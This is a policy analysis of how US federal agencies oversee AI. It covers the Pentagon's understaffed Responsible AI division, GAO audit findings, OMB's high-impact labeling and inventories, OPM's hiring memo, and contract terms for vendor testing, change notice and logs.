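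The office of the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer includes an AI oversight team called the Responsible AI Division. Auditors found that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

The finding comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 report requested by a Senate committee. "Responsible AI" is the Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials told GAO that the division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, while also reducing policy and regulatory barriers. So even this specialist team has the same double role as a civilian chief AI officer.

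A 2023 staffing memo authorized the ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a little-known news site that quotes the report at length. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring.

GAO's audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. The auditors interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department, including the military services, Cyber Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency, about one AI use case each. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO updated the case summaries until March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

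Seven of the ten respondents said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said their office had not identified any operational risks. Four also said that none of the requirements for their use case matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Nine had at least begun formal oversight by setting up or planning oversight bodies in their guidance.

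The three who did not know about monitoring are the most worrying for model behavior, because a change in a model's outputs is easy to miss if nobody is assigned to look for it. But GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. The respondents were also describing their own programs. More staff at headquarters would not solve some of the problems. For example, the Air Force reported that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of vendors' proprietary models.

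The department's Responsible AI Working Council, where its components are supposed to share solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

The report does not establish that the seven empty positions caused all of this. Individual components carry out much of the plan, and officials attributed the missed meetings to competing work, including a generative AI toolkit, though a larger team could presumably have done the toolkit and held the meetings.

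Ten positions seems to have been a reasonable size for the division. Assuming an 1,800-hour year, as before, three people have about 14 hours a year for each of the 378 reported uses, and ten would have about 48. This calculation overstates what the division would need, since the components are supposed to review their own systems, but it also leaves out the division's other work, such as training and guidance.

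GAO recommended that the department address the division's workforce needs and give the council a charter that defines its roles and how often it meets. The department agreed to both recommendations in an email, according to Bot Mutiny. Both remained open in late October 2026, and EconoTimes reports that GAO set no completion date.

The department's record gives some reason for doubt. In an earlier review, GAO made three recommendations about who should define and identify the department's AI workforce, and by when. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out those recommendations and GAO's advice on collaboration. Without an agreed definition of its AI workforce, the department will struggle to show how many AI staff it lacks.

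### The Pentagon office's move down the hierarchy

The restructuring that officials cited began on August 14, 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had the chief digital and AI officer report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". The change also reversed a promotion from 2021, when the department took its AI work out of the chief information officer's organization to give that work more authority.

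Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's earlier AI center, said a move like this signals to the force that AI "isn't a priority", whatever the intent. Other critics feared it would add bureaucratic barriers to deploying AI. But Feinberg argued in his memo that placing AI strategy and engineering under one official would speed up delivery.

In May 2026, Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, saying that the office could now move faster, partly because it no longer had to maintain its own business office, and that AI had become more prominent. There is some evidence for this, as the office had already launched GenAI.mil, which gives the department's personnel access to commercial AI models, and was leading six other priority projects.

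However, both sides are mainly arguing about how quickly the Pentagon can adopt AI. Faster delivery could resolve Shanahan's concern and still leave the testing team understaffed. Officials said they left oversight positions empty because of the restructuring, so the move seems to have made oversight harder in the short term, even if it helped the rest of the office.

DefenseScoop reported a wider "exodus" of senior leaders and technical employees from the office after Trump's second term began, and fiscal 2026 budget documents stated that the office's chief technology officer post no longer existed. Some of those who left might otherwise have helped with testing.

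The new reporting line could also matter in a dispute over a model. An AI officer who wants to stop a tool must now persuade an under secretary, whose job is to deliver technology, before the matter reaches the deputy secretary. The under secretary may still agree, especially if the tool is unreliable enough to embarrass the department.

Senior defense officials reportedly said that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had less influence when it reported to the same under secretary. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024, Congress required the unit's director to report directly to the secretary of defense. The Congressional Research Service raises the possibility of a similar requirement for the chief digital and AI officer.

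## Which uses get scrutiny

A chief AI officer with one or two specialists cannot look closely at every AI tool in a large department. The minimum practices apply only to uses labeled high-impact, so the label largely determines which tools anyone has to test and monitor. Program offices usually propose the label themselves, and agencies have labeled similar tools very differently.

### One hiring tool's path through the process

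In January 2026 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using a screening tool that relies on OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

The process starts with an entry in the use case inventory. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies list uses at every stage from development to retirement, whether they built or bought the AI. Staff describe the problem, the expected benefits and the system's outputs, name any vendor, and state whether the use is high-impact. The form has no field for the model's name or version. If an officer hears that a particular model has started misbehaving, they can search the inventory by vendor, but can find the model only where staff happened to mention it.

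The program then has to decide whether the tool's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. A score that determines who gets an interview probably qualifies. OMB wrote "a" principal basis rather than "the" principal basis, so a score can count even if the recruiter also weighs other things. But OMB does not explain how much weight makes a basis "principal", and most disputes have been about that word.

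Pre-employment screening is also on OMB's list of uses it presumes are high-impact. The list covers AI that "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so an official who thinks a tool doesn't meet that test could argue that the presumption never applied and that the chief AI officer is owed no written notice. But the memo's rule on written notice only makes sense if the categories are broader than the test. The chief AI officer can avoid the argument with an agency rule requiring notice for anything in the 15 subject areas.

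ICE labeled its résumé screener high-impact, so the tool needed all seven minimum practices by April 3, 2026. In January, ICE was still working on testing, the impact assessment, the independent review and the monitoring plan, although the tool's start date had passed. NBC News had already reported that an error in an AI résumé-screening tool sent ICE recruits to offices without training. FedScoop could not tell whether it was the same tool.

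ICE had other options. If it had concluded that recruiters reach their own view of each candidate, an official could have sent the chief AI officer a written determination that the tool was not high-impact. The officer could also have certified a small pilot, say 200 applications in one office, or waived a single practice after a risk assessment. Agencies must publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, or a notice that they have none. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, a web page of the Veterans Affairs inspector general, is one such notice. The public inventory has no field for a pilot certificate, so an outsider can see that a use is labeled a pilot but not whether it was certified.

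Agencies also differ in how they reach a determination. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about 20 compliance plans. At the Energy Department, a working group wrote a checklist. Transportation had a central system for tracking determinations and waivers, and a review committee that advised its chief data and AI officer on effects on safety and rights. The committee gives the officer a second opinion from people outside the program, which is useful when program staff want a low-risk label.

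### How agencies apply the test

Agencies labeled 445 of the 3,611 use cases in OMB's consolidated inventory for 2025 (about 12%) high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total is a poor measure of how much AI the government uses. For example, NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, mainly because the agency changed what it reported, a spokesperson told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

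Three departments account for 86% of the high-impact uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of OMB's file, counts 215 at Veterans Affairs, 114 at Justice and 55 at Homeland Security. Health and Human Services reported the most AI uses of any agency, 447, and labeled two of them high-impact. The Interior Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* lists no high-impact uses.

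Another 110 entries are labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". Homeland Security used this label for 46 active uses in its January inventory. One was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department justified the label by saying that ELITE only produces address data in a standard format, and that this data is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be accurate, but officers could go to the wrong home if the model extracts the wrong address, and the determination does not rule that out.

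Offices have also interpreted the same wording differently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that, within Homeland Security, ICE tended to label a use not high-impact when its output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labeled such uses high-impact and noted that the output was not the "sole basis". At the Justice Department, one office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, and another listed what appears to be the same use as not high-impact. The two offices may use PATTERN for different purposes, but their entries don't give enough detail to tell.

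Critics think some agencies are using the definition to avoid the safeguards. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, questioned whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or opportunistically, and noted that its justifications were two sentences long. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis. She suggested asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. Her test would also include many trivial uses, so agencies would need another way to set priorities.

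One HHS case shows why both readings are plausible. The department's refugee office receives hundreds of "notices of concern" a day about the safety of children released from its care, and has too few staff to review them. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would extract information from these notices and recommend which to handle first, and marked it as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry with a new title and no mention of prioritizing, and the department determined that this use was not high-impact. The new label is easier to defend if the tool no longer ranks the notices. But a model that extracts data can still leave out the one sentence that describes abuse, and a reviewer working through a backlog may not check the original.

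Some evidence suggests that evasion is not widespread. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 kept an equivalent label, while 32 lost it and eight others gained it. Narrower rules may explain some of the downgrades. The 2024 list of presumed uses covered AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, which is easier to satisfy than the later "principal basis" test. Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including one that triages threats for FBI field offices. An officer with time for only a few checks should probably start with cases like that one, where the label has changed and an error could be serious.

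### Why chatbots and coding agents can fall outside

OMB's test depends on the decision an AI system is used for, but a general chatbot isn't tied to a particular decision until an employee asks it something. If the agency's entry describes the chatbot as an office productivity tool, a disability claim summary that an employee writes with it can escape scrutiny, even though a false statement in the summary could affect someone's benefits.

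OMB's reporting guidance makes these tools harder to see. Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, by certifying on a form that they exist. These include writing first drafts, summarizing long reports, generating code, searching agency information and sorting incoming email. OMB says commercial AI is so widespread that listing every instance would be impracticable. Collective reporting is sensible up to a point, since Brookings found that some agencies had been listing the same tool several times for different offices, or listing statistical programming languages as AI uses. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

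The 20 categories describe tasks and don't distinguish how much the AI does by itself. "Generating code" covers a tool that suggests the next line to a programmer, and could also cover an agent that edits files, runs programs and submits changes. The agent can do much more damage, as the UK AI Security Institute's July test showed. It usually writes code for an internal system, so its output may not be a principal basis for a decision about anyone. An agent that writes software for a dam's controls could still qualify, because OMB's definition includes effects on critical infrastructure, but one that maintains an agency's website probably would not.

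Whether a security tool gets its own entry depends heavily on the agency's judgment. Managing or implementing security controls with AI is one of the 20 common uses, but Veterans Affairs gave a separate entry and a high-impact label to a tool that detects unusual behavior on its network and automatically enforces restrictions. Another agency could include a similar tool in the collective report if it judged the tool not high-impact.

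Many people use these products. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Military Times reported that more than 50,000 people at Veterans Affairs use commercial AI products such as Microsoft Copilot Chat and GitHub Copilot. Some agencies publish more than a certification. The Department of Energy (DOE), for example, includes estimated license counts for each category, so an officer can at least see where a vendor's update would reach the most people.

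A chatbot can also count as high-impact when an agency gives it a specific job. Veterans Affairs applies that label to the chatbot on its public website, which seems right because a veteran may act on a wrong answer without any employee seeing the exchange.

### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3 deadline and checked their answers against their inventories.

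| Agency | Change around the deadline | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and rolled back or retired four others | No reasons given for individual retirements |
| Energy | Relabeled two Copilot uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact | Did not answer FedScoop's questions |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabeled a records management system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use had not met every requirement |
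| NASA | Removed uses that did not meet the requirements | Independent review and monitoring plan unfinished for its one high-impact use |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot | No appeal process listed for its other two high-impact uses |
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short, according to a spokesperson | Nothing listed as non-compliant |
| General Services Administration | Published its overdue inventory | No risk levels in the inventory |
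| Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No public update when FedScoop published | Compliance unknown |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most work to do, and its result is the best sign that the deadline had an effect. Of the department's 215 high-impact entries, only the 90 deployed tools needed the safeguards, because the rest were retired or not yet deployed. The department moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them. It may have withdrawn them because they could not meet the requirements, which is what the rule is for, or for unrelated reasons such as an expiring contract.

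The two uses Energy relabeled were Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, a product for building custom assistants. Relabeling Copilot for Microsoft 365 is defensible, since drafting and summarizing are rarely the basis for a serious decision, and the original label may have been a mistake. Relabeling Copilot Studio is harder to judge because the risk depends on what employees build with it. They could, for example, build an assistant that screens safety reports.

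Energy and EPA both removed labels just as those labels would have imposed requirements on them, which looks suspicious. But an honest correction would often come at the same time, because a deadline is when staff look properly at an entry they filled in hastily months earlier. A written explanation would help distinguish a correction from an attempt to avoid the requirements, especially if it described how employees actually use the tool. EPA told FedScoop that it was still confirming the status of its uses. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists files dated April 7 and May 4, after the original release on February 10, so the agency seems to have kept revising it.

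There were almost no waivers. None of the 20 or so compliance plans from 2025 disclosed an approved waiver. In April 2026, FedScoop found one in use at Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. According to the tool's entry, the chief AI officer had waived the independent review and reported this to OMB. But the same entry labels the tool not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. The laboratory may have changed the label after getting the waiver, or may have followed the practices voluntarily and recorded the exception.

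Waivers may be scarce because most programs can meet the requirements, or because a low-risk label is easier to get. A waiver involves much more paperwork than a determination that a use is not high-impact, and the chief AI officer must personally decide on it. A program manager who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to prefer the determination. The 110 entries determined not to be high-impact are consistent with the second explanation.

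### Homeland Security's late revision

Homeland Security had more at stake than most agencies. In January it listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and in use since May 2025. The app lets immigration agents identify people by face or fingerprint. ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or monitoring plan, and it had no established fail-safe or appeal process. When FedScoop checked on the April deadline, the department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because agencies had known the date for a year.

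When the department did revise its inventory, it downgraded one use from high-impact without giving a reason and deleted some of the answers about safeguards. It also relabeled a tool in operation since September 2025 as a pilot and upgraded one use to high-impact.

A critic would see the downgrade, the deletions and the new pilot label as ways to escape the deadline, since each can hide an unmet requirement. The pilot label is the most questionable because the tool had been running for about seven months by April 3, and its exemption would depend on the chief AI officer's certification. If the officer signed a certificate in September that included an end date, the new label only corrected the inventory. If the officer signed it after the deadline or not at all, the tool was operating without an exemption.

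The other changes may also have innocent explanations. OMB requires answers about safeguards only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so staff may delete those answers when a use becomes a pilot or loses its label. The department may have made a proper determination before the downgrade and not published it. And a department trying only to reduce its obligations would have had little reason to upgrade a use. But deleting answers removes a record of which safeguards were unfinished, which is useful to the next officer whatever the label. An officer should keep the old version of every entry and the reason for each change.

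### The August 2026 hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) later gave agencies a way to keep many hiring tools out of the high-impact category. On August 27, OPM's director advised in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that several uses are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer, and helping officials evaluate applicants. Helping evaluate applicants includes résumé screening, despite OMB's presumption that it is high-impact.

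Kupor reconciled the two documents through the principal-basis test. If an official independently reviews the applicant's records and decides on that basis, the AI summary is only an aid. The test is "functional, not formal", so a human signature is not enough. If officials approve the AI's output without checking the records, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. Kupor described these as OPM's views, developed in consultation with OMB, and acknowledged that M-25-21 prevails if they conflict with it. Agencies still have to make their own determinations and document them to the chief AI officer.

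OPM's chief information officer explained the motive. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr wrote that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and an employee who tries something new takes the blame if it goes wrong, while other parts of the agency get the benefits. The criticism of agencies' caution is fair for drafting, since a recruiter who uses AI to write the first version of a job announcement does not obviously need an impact assessment.

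Screening is a harder case because the time savings conflict with the condition that makes it low-risk. Suppose an official needs ten minutes to read each of 300 job applications, or 50 hours in all. Reading AI summaries instead, at two minutes each, takes ten hours. Most of the 40 hours saved come from not reading the full applications, but Kupor's argument depends on the official reviewing them. The AI can speed up that review by pointing to the relevant lines, which helps the official confirm what the model found but does much less to reveal a qualification the model missed.

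The memo partly addresses this. Kupor called for agencies to check accuracy by sampling, especially for decisions that would remove an applicant from consideration. Before deploying any hiring tool, and periodically afterward, agencies must also verify that AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly. Tools labeled low-risk therefore still get some checks on model behavior, though these are narrower than the minimum practices.

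Anex-Ries told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. His main concern was that tools that assess applicants and make recommendations could have a large effect on who gets hired without being subject to the minimum practices. He also pointed out that labeling a tool high-impact does not forbid its use, which Kupor acknowledges in his memo.

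The memo's conditions are stricter than its conclusion, and a busy human resources office may remember only the conclusion. A chief AI officer who receives one of these determinations can ask for files in which the AI made a mistake. If officials usually caught the mistakes, they were probably exercising their own judgment. If the mistakes went uncorrected, the AI's output was deciding the outcome, and the officer has good grounds to overrule the determination. Frequent agreement between officials and the tool would be weaker evidence that the AI was deciding, because officials exercising their own judgment would also agree often with an accurate tool.

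### What a completed field proves

An officer can learn little from the inventory about how a model behaves. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the descriptions as too short, typically a sentence and rarely more than a paragraph. Some agencies leave out the permanent ID numbers readers need to follow a use from year to year, and an agency can drop a retired use after listing it as retired once. An officer trying to learn whether a tool has changed would often have to match entries by name.

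The safeguard fields are mostly multiple choice. Agencies answer whether they have tested the AI, completed an impact assessment and had an independent review, and whether they have a process for ongoing monitoring. The form has no fields for how many cases they tested, how often the model was wrong, which version they used or what error rate they would accept. An agency could truthfully answer "yes" on testing for a tool that failed half its tests. The monitoring answer is even weaker evidence, because a process can exist before anyone has looked at any outputs.

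Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards, counting "in progress" answers as missing. AI Analytics found that 45 of the 445 high-impact uses had completed pre-deployment testing, 82 had testing in progress, and 318 had no answer. The 318 blanks overstate the lack of testing, because agencies do not have to fill in the field for uses they have not fully deployed, and a tool may have been tested even if the field is blank.

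The 45 completed tests are hard to reconcile with the 90 deployed uses for which Veterans Affairs had filled in its fields. Either OMB's consolidated file lacks the department's April changes, or the department filled in many fields with answers such as "in progress". An officer comparing agencies should therefore use each agency's latest inventory and read the actual answers.

A few entries do contain real information about performance. Veterans Affairs reports 98.12% accuracy for a tool that fills in memos about veterans' exposure to toxic substances, and the department has used it on more than 181,000 forms. If the figure means 98.12% of forms were correct, roughly 3,400 contained an error. If it refers to individual answers, and each form has several, the number of affected forms could be much higher. Either way, the officer would need to know how many errors claims processors caught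 and whether the rest cost veterans money.

Completed fields are still useful because they make specific claims that others can check. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. Without those fields, a reporter would have had only the spokesperson's assurance. GAO auditors told Military Times that oversight needs a paper trail an independent third party can follow. For an officer, that means asking for the test results behind each "yes", starting with the uses where an error would do the most harm.

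The agency may not have those results. OMB lets an agency without access to a model send test data to the vendor and rely on the results it gets back, so an agency can answer "yes" about a test that no federal employee ran. According to MeriTalk, Homeland Security disclosed that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the Mobile Fortify app. ICE may have tested the finished app, but any error rates for the underlying models would have to come from whoever built or evaluated them.

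## What contracts can make vendors disclose and permit

An agency that depends on a vendor's test results, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement may for the Mobile Fortify app, gets them only if the vendor agrees to provide them. Commercial language models usually run on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Agency employees can't inspect a model's weights, find out what the developer trained it on, or tell from the screen whether the developer has replaced it. OMB's memos bind agencies rather than vendors, so a vendor's duty to explain any of this comes mainly from the contract.

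Chief AI officers don't sign contracts, so they have the most influence before someone else signs. In *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies to form cross-office teams for AI purchases. He suggested including people with expertise in acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and other fields, but did not list AI. A chief AI officer may therefore have to ask to join.

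### The terms that matter for model behavior

Vought's memo M-25-22, issued the same day as M-25-21, governs how agencies buy AI. The table lists the contract terms that would help an officer most with model behavior, and how M-25-22 addresses each.

| Contract term | What it gives the officer | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | Error rates on the agency's own cases | Required |
| Right to share or publish results | Other offices and outsiders can check the findings | Contracts must not forbid internal disclosure; nothing on publication |
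| Notice before a change | Time to test again | Agencies "should consider" it for new features |
| Notice before retirement | Time to find and test a replacement | No notice term, though agencies should plan for components to remain available |
| Fixed version | Earlier test results stay valid | Not required; agencies may ask for a return to the old version if a new one performs badly |
| Access to logs | A record of what the model produced in a disputed case | Not mentioned |
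| Incident reports | Warning of failures that other customers have seen | Not mentioned |
| Documents on known limits | A list of weaknesses to test first | Encouraged, and more firmly for high-impact uses |

The memo's firmest requirements are on testing. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every quarter, and vendors must allow the access and time this takes. For independent evaluations, the agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and stay hidden from the vendor. Otherwise the vendor could train the model on the test questions, making a high score unreliable.

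Hiding test questions from a vendor is difficult when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the agency has to send the questions there to get answers. The memo helps by requiring contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent. An officer could ask for contract language confirming that this covers test questions and requiring the vendor to delete them afterward.

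The memo also lets the vendor run the tests where that is more appropriate. The agency must then watch the testing closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. An officer who receives only a one-page summary with an accuracy figure has good grounds to ask for more detail.

OMB is much less demanding about changes to the model, which is odd because a change is the main reason to test again. An agency that tests every quarter and gets no notice of updates could use a worse model for almost three months before finding out. A fixed version would prevent this, but it would also keep the old model's flaws, including security flaws, so an officer should probably ask for a version that stays fixed for only a limited time.

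Logs and incident reports matter most after something has gone wrong. If a family appeals a denial of benefits, a log of the model's version, input and output can show whether the model invented the family's income. If the log leaves out the version, the officer can't tell whether the errors began with an update. Incident reports give the agency information it can't gather itself, since the vendor may have heard about the same failure from many other customers.

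M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews or extends after that date. A renewal is a good time to ask for better terms because the vendor wants to keep the agency as a customer. Like M-25-21, the memo excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, but Vought notes that it would probably cover word processing software an agency uses mainly for its AI.

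M-25-22, the purchasing memo, adopts M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI but paraphrases "a principal basis" as "the primary basis". A contracting official who reads only M-25-22 could therefore leave the safeguards out of a contract for a tool that is one of several bases for a decision.

### The "unbiased AI" memo

OMB added requirements for language models in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July order on "woke AI", which sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not slant its answers toward an ideology, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into it.

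An agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarizes the training, known risks and test scores
- user resources, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox

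The card is the most useful of these to a chief AI officer, because it may describe weaknesses that the agency can test for. But large developers often publish these documents anyway, so the minimum list may add little to what an officer could already download. A card also describes the model in general, so it doesn't show how often the benefits office's own screening tool invents an income figure.

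The memo's optional list is better. Depending on the planned use, an agency can ask for the standing instructions the developer gives the model, the kinds of output its filters block, the results of bias tests, and accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions. It can also ask a company reselling another developer's model what it has changed. Vought advises agencies against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, which few chief AI officers would have the staff to study.

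M-26-04 addresses only part of model behavior. The truth-seeking principle covers invented facts and arguably some flattery, as when a model endorses an investigator's mistaken theory. But neither principle deals directly with prompt injection or with agents that take unrequested actions. The memo uses "bias" largely to mean political bias. Vought's example of a bias test, pairs of prompts on politically oriented topics, would not reveal whether a screening tool makes more errors for one ethnic group than another.

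Agencies should make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right for the minimum list, which does not require agencies to run any tests, though M-25-22 still gives them a right to run their own. The second is only partly right, because agencies should change existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before exercising an option to extend them. A long contract could still continue unchanged for some time.

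The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it. It required agencies to create a process by March 11, 2026, for employees to report outputs that violate the principles. Until the memo expires, an officer could also use that process to collect reports of other bad outputs, with little extra work.

### The General Services Administration's clause

OMB tells agencies what their contracts should cover but mostly leaves the wording to them. The General Services Administration (GSA) has now written a standard clause for language models, 552.239-7001. Its title refers to "basic safeguarding of data", and much of it concerns who may use government data, but a few provisions cover how the model behaves.

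GSA published the first draft of its AI clause in March 2026, soon after the government's public break with Anthropic (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*). A revised draft followed in June and drew more than 75 comments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA then issued the clause as a "class deviation", which let it skip formal rulemaking for now. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

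The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, or an office tool in which a language model is a material feature, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It could therefore cover some of the embedded AI that M-25-22 leaves out. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those users accept by clicking a button. GSA scheduled the clause to be added on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of contracts with prices already negotiated.

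Under the final text, a vendor must tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or makes outputs less accurate or truthful. The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. GSA gave the right to suspend use to the government as a whole, so each agency still has to decide who can exercise it, and a chief AI officer should try to be one of them.

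The seven-day notice depends on the vendor recognizing that a change made the model worse, which is a serious weakness. When OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, it presumably thought the update was an improvement, so it would have had little reason to send a notice under this clause until complaints came in. An officer who wants notice before every change should write that into the agency's own order.

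The clause also requires the vendor to report a material violation of its terms within 72 hours. This is narrower than a duty to report incidents, because a model can give a veteran the wrong filing deadline without the vendor violating the clause. The report goes to the contracting officer, who may not realize what it means for the benefits office, so the chief AI officer should arrange to receive a copy.

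Vendors objected to the June draft on several points. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, wanted a risk-based standard in place of the "material change" wording. It also asked GSA to preserve standard commercial terms and to recognize the burden on small businesses.

The complaint about "material change" has some merit, because developers adjust their products constantly and often struggle to predict which changes will matter. But a risk-based standard would leave that judgment to the vendor, which is also the weakness of the seven-day notice. An objective trigger, such as any change to the model's weights or standing instructions, would be better. The vendor would know when it had made such a change, and the agency could judge whether the change was harmful.

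Contractors also objected to passing the obligations down to model developers. PSC, an association of government contractors, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download (PSC 2026). That seems right, since a developer that gives its model away may not know that a federal contractor is using it. Nvidia argued in its comments that obligations should depend on who handles the data rather than who made the model. GSA largely accepted this, and the final clause passes obligations only to subcontractors that handle government data.

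Palantir, Microsoft and others also disliked the "unbiased AI" language, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA removed most of it. A vendor now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate and objective. This standard is realistic because no developer can guarantee that a language model will never invent a fact. Agencies still have to follow M-26-04, so an officer shouldn't assume the GSA clause alone satisfies it.

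GSA officials said at a July listening session that they wanted to protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly and with confidence, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A spokesperson later said that the revisions reduced duplicate compliance work and made the clause more commercially workable. These aims are reasonable, because a clause that the main developers refuse to sign would protect nobody. But trade secrets may still limit what an officer can see, because the June draft exempted them from the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

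### What GAO found in 13 AI purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes what happened when agencies bought AI without terms like these. The auditors examined 13 acquisitions: four each at Defense and Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved and Commerce Department staff. They chose the acquisitions for variety, so the results don't represent all federal purchases. The newest contract or agreement dates from February 2025, two months before M-25-22, so the study can't show whether the memo has helped.

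The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted to use generative AI to help communities write plans for natural disasters. Awarding a new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one. That limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

FEMA's other AI purchase in the study was a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images. Officials found that it struggled to tell different kinds of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not have learned of it. A contract can make a vendor disclose known limits, but agencies also have to record the ones they discover.

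Some agencies bought AI to solve a particular problem, while others received AI they hadn't asked for. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GAO warned that agencies that accept such offers without adding AI terms to the contract run a greater risk of "model drift", its term for reliability that declines over time. Most of the agreements were for services rather than products, so continuing access to the vendor matters more than a single test at delivery.

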